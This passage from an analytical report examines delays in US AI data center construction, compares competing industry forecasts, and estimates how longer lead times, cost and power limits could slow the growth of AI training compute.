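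A model based on past projects may label an unusually fast builder as late. SynMax's results have also varied with its definition of a delay. In late 2025, SynMax's *Beyond the Hype* classed about 22% of the 35 GW due in 2025 and 2026 as delayed, counting sites with no construction activity. The rise from 22% to almost 40% may reflect the stricter definition more than a real increase in delays.

By June 2026 SynMax was measuring progress against the dates that companies had given investors or that its partner IIR Energy had recorded. It found several projects running ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters. The outlook for late 2027 was worse, because companies had postponed about 4.5 GW until then. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead, but many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared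 land by the same stage. Construction, installation and testing also take 18 months in the worked schedule, so a campus where work has not started a year before its promised opening will almost certainly open late.

#### Jefferies

The investment bank Jefferies found in June 2026 that 12 GW of the 24 GW due in the United States that year was under construction, according to The Register. Sightline's US figures were about 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW due. The shares under construction are similar, at 50% and about 42%, but Jefferies counts twice as much planned capacity.

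Jefferies and Sightline also disagree about how much capacity became operational in 2025. BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery* gives Jefferies' figure as 8.9 GW, while Axios gives Sightline's as nearly 6 GW. Some of the difference may come from smaller data centers, which Sightline leaves out. Because the firms' figures for last year differ by almost 50%, their percentages for this year should carry a wide margin of error.

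### SemiAnalysis's reply

SemiAnalysis published its reply in June 2026, after news sites had turned Sightline's forecast into a claim that half of the year's US data centers were delayed or canceled. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* had such a headline. In February, Sightline's database contained nine cancellations, about 1% of its 777 projects. But Sightline analyst Olivia Wang warned that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

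Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's sample leans toward speculative announcements, and that almost all the capacity reported as late was never likely to open in 2026. One example is Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas whose first 300 MW was due that year. Satellite images showed no work at the site, and its developer's website had little more than a contact button. SemiAnalysis either expects such projects to open in 2028 or later or leaves them out, so its forecast doesn't change when they are delayed.

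Knuhtsen and colleagues report that their forecast for data centers that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5% over the same six months, compared with 1% for hyperscalers' own data centers. They also say that they "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. But they were writing in June, so they could show only that their number matched the company's own guidance.

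SemiAnalysis's and Sightline's forecasts could both be right, because SemiAnalysis's already allows for many missed dates. For example, if developers announce 16 GW, a forecaster expects 10 GW, and 10 GW opens, then the forecast is right even though 38% of the announced capacity is late.

All three firms sell data or forecasts. SynMax and Currence benefit if clients distrust announced dates, and SemiAnalysis benefits if clients distrust cheaper trackers. Currence launched a paid data center tracking service on the day it announced its new name, and said that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built.

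### Who was closer by December 2026

A full count for 2026 has to wait until the year ends, but some partial evidence is available.

Projects were running into more trouble by the autumn. The regulatory research firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large US projects that officials had refused or developers had delayed or withdrawn during 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) says all 47 fell through, which overstates the finding because some were only delayed.

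*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations had doubled by November and that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. That would be about 1.7 GW of capacity at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, or more than 5 GW if the $64 billion covers only land and buildings.

Data center construction kept growing despite reported delays and cancellations. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring Despite Some Bumps* says these setbacks are real but "not the whole story". In August the property firm CBRE reported record construction and a vacancy rate of only 1.4% in the main US markets (Vincent, 2026).

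Longer-range forecasts are more pessimistic. Goldman Sachs expected 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online within two years, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Christian reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned facilities feasible.

The best evidence on what becomes of very large proposals comes from Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which looks back at projects that developers proposed between 2021 and 2024:

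| Status in January 2026 | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| First phases running | 12% |
| Moving ahead, nothing running yet | 37% |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% |
| Canceled | 3% |

Some of these projects were barely a year old, so the 12% will rise. But the 48% supports SemiAnalysis's view that much announced capacity was never close to opening, and Sightline's view that announced dates are unreliable.

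Frontier campuses did better. Epoch AI had expected five of them to reach a gigawatt in 2026. Three did so by late November, two to four months late, and only Prometheus has clearly had a long delay.

On this evidence, SemiAnalysis was closer for campuses with a wealthy tenant, secured power and construction under way. These usually open a few months late, which may still fall within the promised year. Sightline's range seems a better guide to announcements in general, and for a new developer with no power supply, even 50% could be too low. Hyperscalers can be late too. SynMax found in June that Microsoft's dates were the most aggressive relative to progress on the ground.

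Almost half of the US data centers in planning or construction belong to companies building their first one, according to the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week. Wang found that delays were most common among smaller and newer companies.

A year-end count will be useful only if it compares each opening with the date promised at the start of the year. Developers often change their dates quietly, so a project that moves its target from June to December can still be counted as on time. SynMax therefore now records both the original date and the current one. QTS, which developed Fairwater Atlanta for Microsoft, is one of the few developers to publish the status of its projects. It has announced almost 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026 despite a commitment to open by the end of 2025.

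### Causes of delay

The surveys and news reports cite mostly the same causes of delay. The last column of the table lists the evidence that would show that a given cause set a campus's finishing date.

| Problem | Named by | Evidence that it set the date |
|---|---|---|
| Too little power | Latitude Media, Tom's Hardware | Finished halls have no electricity, as at Prometheus |
| Missing electrical or cooling equipment | TechRadar, Martucci | A hall is complete except for a few items, such as the chillers at Vineland |
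| Permits and local opposition | Latitude Media, Vincent | Money and equipment are ready, but officials haven't approved the work |
| Too few electricians and pipe fitters | Tom's Hardware, Martucci | Equipment is on site, but nobody is free to install it |
| Financing | 정, Christian | The site has permits and power, but contractors haven't started |
| Chip shortages | TechRadar | Powered halls have no racks |
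| Unrealistic dates | Knuhtsen and colleagues | Every step took a normal amount of time, and the project was still late |

#### Telling a cause from a complaint

A problem caused a delay only if the campus would have opened sooner without it. In the worked schedule, the chips have nine months of float, so the cluster opens on the same day even if they arrive five months late. Andrew Likens of Crusoe told Bloomberg that one late part of the supply chain can stop a whole project from delivering, according to TechRadar, but this is true only of parts with no float left.

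Project Jupiter comes close to a test of which step sets the finishing date. Despite the campus's switch from turbines to fuel cells, SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power to 2029 because of the missing pipeline. The switch should have brought the opening forward if the air permit had been the only thing holding up the campus. The permit was a real problem, but by then the pipeline was going to take longer.

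Removing one problem at a time doesn't always reveal the cause of a delay. If the turbines and the building in the worked schedule both slipped to month 30, fixing only one of them would save no time. Each contractor could truthfully say that the project would have been just as late without its delay. At Denton, where permits, a redesign and bad weather overlapped, it may be impossible to assign the lost months to any one of them.

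A shortage that affects everyone also can't by itself explain why some campuses open on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for tap-changer bushings, small components that a large transformer can't ship without. These waits could delay a developer that orders transformers now by years, but may hardly affect one that ordered years ago. For the developer ordering now, ordering late is as much a cause of the delay as the shortage. In February, Sightline found that developers with early contracts for power and equipment were opening capacity quickly, according to Axios.

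Companies' explanations for delays also depend on who would have to pay. A contract may excuse a delay caused by a government decision but not one caused by poor planning, so a late developer has an incentive to blame the permit. Oracle's force majeure notice at Project Jupiter is a claim of this kind. The pipeline is missing, but the notice doesn't show that everything else would have been ready by the target date.

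## Whether longer lead times slow the growth of training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. For leading models it has been growing about fivefold a year. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this growth would soon slow, because larger projects take longer and investors want to see the returns on one project before they pay for a much larger one.

The argument goes as follows:

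1. More compute costs more money. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed almost $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion.
2. Nobody knows how much the resulting models would earn. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers didn't take the figure seriously.
3. Investors therefore expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns after each stage.
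4. Each stage takes longer than the one before, because it needs new data centers, then power plants, and eventually new chip factories.
5. The returns arrive later each time, and so does the money for the next stage.

The table gives the main obstacle at each level of investment. Its lead times include training and releasing the model.

| Main obstacle | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
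| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI sums this up as about one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. The table roughly supports that. Building a factory for $300 billion takes about 1,700 times the investment of buying chips for about $170 million, and its lead time is four years longer. That works out to about 1.2 extra years for each tenfold increase in investment.

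The article isn't entirely consistent, though. Its table gives 2 to 3 years for a very large data center, but its text gives 1 to 3 years. One of the examples in the text, Meta's Hyperion, takes 4 to 5 years. Near the end, the article changes the extra lead time per tenfold increase from a year to eight months, and calls four months plausible.

### How a trillion dollars of compute moves from 2030 to 2035

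Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute. OpenAI's spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion to $13 billion in a year, so the article assumes growth of 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the time needed to reach $1 trillion is:

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) = 5.3 years

Counting from mid-2025, OpenAI would get there in late 2030. Longer lead times, according to the article, would delay this to around 2035.

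One extra year per tenfold increase isn't enough to explain such a long delay. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so the last project would take 1.8 years longer than the first. If that were the whole effect, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in 2032.

To get to 2035, the extra waiting has to add up from one project to the next. Suppose OpenAI expands in rounds, each of which multiplies its compute by 2.2 and would take a year without the extra lead time. It starts a round only when the previous one is finished:

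| Round | Compute at the end | Extra wait in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 0.3 years |
| 2 | $73 billion | 0.7 years |
| 3 | $160 billion | 1.0 years |
| 4 | $351 billion | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $773 billion | 1.7 years |

The five rounds take five years plus 5.1 years of extra waiting, so OpenAI would have $773 billion of compute in mid-2035 and $1 trillion about a year later. If each wait depends on compute at the start of the round instead of the end, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2034. The published date of around 2035 is between these two estimates for $1 trillion.

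The result therefore depends on whether the waits add up, as well as on how long they are:

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | $1 trillion if only the last project's extra wait matters | $1 trillion if every round waits for the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2032 | 2034 to 2036 |
| 8 months | 2032 | 2033 to 2034 |
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |

### What changes if companies don't wait

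A company can start its next campus before the last one opens. Suppose it builds four campuses, each twice as large as the one before. The first takes 24 months, and each doubling adds four months, or about a year per tenfold increase in size.

| Campus | Size | Lead time | Start and opening if the company waits | Start and opening with a new start every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 GW | 24 months | Month 0 to 24 | Month 0 to 24 |
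| B | 2 GW | 28 months | Month 24 to 52 | Month 12 to 40 |
| C | 4 GW | 32 months | Month 52 to 84 | Month 24 to 56 |
| D | 8 GW | 36 months | Month 84 to 120 | Month 36 to 72 |

If the company finishes each campus before starting the next, its largest campus grows about 1.3-fold a year, and the 8 GW campus opens after ten years. If the projects overlap, a campus twice as large as the last opens every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold growth a year, and the 8 GW campus opens after six years.

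If all four campuses had the same lead time, whether 24 months or five years, the overlapping ones would open a year apart. A long lead time delays the first opening, but growth after that slows only if lead times keep getting longer. In this example they do, so the doubling time rises from 12 months to 16.

Overlapping projects are risky because the company has to commit much more money before it knows the returns. When it starts campus D in month 36, only campus A is running. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the company has committed $570 billion to 15 GW but can use 1 GW.

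Ordering the chips separately reduces this risk. Chips, servers and networking make up $26 billion of the $38 billion. If they take 10 months to arrive and four months to install and test, the company can order them for campus B in month 26, two months after campus A opens. Until then it has committed only $24 billion to campus B and can still decide not to spend the other $52 billion. If it does the same at every campus, its total commitment in month 36 falls from $570 billion to $258 billion. But when chips are scarce, a company may have to reserve them much earlier.

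#### What companies have done so far

The largest builders have not waited:

- Meta started clearing land for Hyperion in December 2024, well before the first part of Prometheus opened in the autumn of 2025.
- OpenAI's partners started work on six more US sites between August 2025 and January 2026, when Abilene had at most two buildings running.
- At the end of October 2025, Google had six campuses under construction that had no computing capacity yet, according to the site records that Epoch AI published in June 2026.
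- In November 2026 SpaceX confirmed that it was behind a proposed campus of up to 6 GW in Arizona, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, while it was still expanding Colossus 2.

They could do this partly because lenders don't necessarily need to see returns. At the sites for Anthropic, for example, lenders could rely on guarantees from Google and Broadcom.

Epoch AI acknowledges that investors might not have to wait if better benchmarks could predict a model's economic value before its release. It also mentions ways to shorten lead times, such as starting on permits before funding is in place, a government program with massive upfront spending, or using robots in construction. It still expects a slowdown because it doubts these measures will be enough.

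Some of the campuses that developers start may never open. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers larger than 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that customers will use 25% of the planned power. That figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out the power used by data centers that open below their planned size. The estimate includes many speculative proposals, so a frontier developer would lose fewer projects. The developer may still have to start more capacity than it needs.

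The premise that investors wait therefore doesn't describe the past two years well, but it could become more accurate as projects grow. A company that can afford to have $258 billion committed at once may not be able to afford ten times as much. AI developers also depend on chip factories owned by other companies. TSMC checks that data centers are actually being built before it adds capacity, and developers can't avoid waiting for that decision by overlapping their own projects.

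### How fast the largest site has grown

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. The estimate is based on only about ten record-setting sites and expansions. When Epoch randomly varied the dates and capacities to reflect its uncertainty, most results fell between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

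Two of those records belonged to Prometheus, whose early figures were too high. The trend hardly depends on them, because New Carlisle was almost as large at the time. The trend has also held since June. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million in late November 2026, which is again a doubling every seven months.

Most of the record-holding sites took longer than seven months to build, and some took more than two years. Capacity could double faster than anyone could build a campus because several companies were building at the same time, and the record passed between Google, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

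Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The remaining factor of about 1.4 in the yearly growth of computing capacity comes from chips that do more work per watt. These gains don't require a larger building or power supply, so longer lead times for construction and power affect only part of that growth.

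#### The gap expected in 2027

In the same June analysis, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight campus in Texas would then reach 2 million in October 2027, compared with 3.9 million for the largest site if the old trend had continued. Epoch AI expected two larger campuses, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the size of the largest site back to the trend around the end of 2027.

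The newest projections for those campuses are much lower. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* and the latest Hyperion update date from late November, and Epoch AI's *Goodnight* and the Wisconsin projection date from July.

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Newest estimate | Old trend on the newest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1.5 million in November 2026 | 1.4 million |
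| Goodnight | 2.0 million in October 2027 | 2.0 million in the last quarter of 2027 | At least 3.9 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million in November 2027 | 2.3 million in November 2027 | 4.5 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | After the end of the forecast | 4.5 million in the second quarter of 2028 | About 8 million |
| Hyperion | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million at the end of 2028 | 17 million |

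Colossus 2 has done better than expected, so there was no pause in the second half of 2026. The slowdown in 2027 now looks deeper. From late November 2026 to November 2027, the record would grow by a factor of only about 1.5. If Fairwater Wisconsin then opens on schedule, the record will have doubled about every 11 months since November 2026, or about every 16 months if it opens eight months late.

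Longer lead times explain only some of this. Hyperion is the clearest case, because Epoch AI expects its finished buildings to wait for gas plants, as the lead-time argument predicts for a site so large that it needs new power plants. For the Wisconsin site, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, while the current projection works out to about 2.7 GW in the second quarter of 2028.

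At Cedar Rapids, by contrast, the completion date hasn't changed. In October, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the campus's computing capacity, replacing many of the Rubin chips it had assumed with older B300s. The campus will have less capacity than expected even if construction goes to plan.

New projects could also fill part of the gap. Baxtel reports that SpaceX is adding two sites in Southaven to the Colossus 2 complex, with 420,000 more GPUs. If each GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, like the B300s at Abilene, the sites would add roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If they opened in 2027, and the current estimate for Colossus 2 doesn't already include some of these GPUs, the complex could pass 2.5 million H100-equivalents before Cedar Rapids is complete, though that would still be well below the old trend.

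The size of the largest site only partly tests the lead-time argument, because the argument is about a company's total compute. If a company built five medium-sized campuses instead of one huge one, its total compute could keep growing even if the largest site got no bigger.

### Money and power as limits

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, also expects a slowdown after about 2028, but because of cost. He calculates that between 2022 and 2026 the computing power of the largest training systems grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year and their cost by a factor of 2.35. At that pace, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers $140 billion just about possible, but $770 billion out of reach unless AI becomes far more capable and profitable by then.

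Once spending stops growing, companies get more compute only as it becomes cheaper. Nesov estimates that the same money buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and repeating that growth at the slower rate would take another 22 years, until about 2050. He later suggested about 2045 instead, because AI companies' budgets would probably still grow somewhat.

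Nesov's slowdown would happen even if every campus opened on time. But a shortage of money would also make longer lead times more harmful, because a company that can't pay for overlapping projects has to wait for one to earn money before starting the next.

Current plans are somewhat below Nesov's spending trend. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Wisconsin will cost $85.7 billion when it is complete in 2028, compared with $140 billion on his trend, although a training system could include more than one campus. Nesov also thought the largest sites of 2028 would more likely have about 2 GW than 5 GW. That looks like a good guess, since Wisconsin should have about 2.3 GW of IT power.

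The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, concludes that power supply is unlikely to stop the growth of training compute this decade. This is consistent with the lead-time argument, because growth can slow a great deal without stopping. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would rise from 1.2 GW in November 2026 to about 37 GW at the end of 2030. That is more than three times New York City's peak demand, which Epoch AI gives as 11 GW. To stay on the trend, a 6 GW campus like the one SpaceX has proposed in Arizona would have to be fully open in 2028, but the company was still applying for land-use approval in November 2026. Power supply may well allow training compute to keep growing, but probably not at the recent pace on a single site.

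### Why training runs can keep growing for a year or two

A company's largest training run uses only part of its compute, and the rest goes to experiments, smaller models and serving customers. When total compute grows more slowly, the company can keep increasing its largest run by giving it a bigger share.

Suppose a company's total compute triples each year, but it wants the compute used in its largest training run to grow fivefold each year. The run's share of the total has to grow about 1.67 times (5 ÷ 3) each year. If the run starts with 40% of the total, it needs 67% after one year and 111% after two, which is impossible. Once the run uses all of the company's compute, it can't grow faster than the total.

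In 2025, Epoch AI expected that AI developers could continue fivefold growth this way for another one to two years. The reserve could therefore run out in 2026 or 2027, about when the largest sites are also projected to grow more slowly.

Training across several sites has a similar effect. If a company has one campus with 1 million H100-equivalents and two with 500,000 each, linking all three would double the chips available for one run. That would sustain the recent rate of growth for about seven months without a larger campus. The company can link each campus only once, so after that it needs new ones.

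Both methods take chips away from experiments and from serving customers. Researchers may then find fewer ways to train models efficiently, and the company earns less money for its next campus. A slowdown in construction could therefore start to affect AI progress while the largest training runs are still growing fivefold a year.
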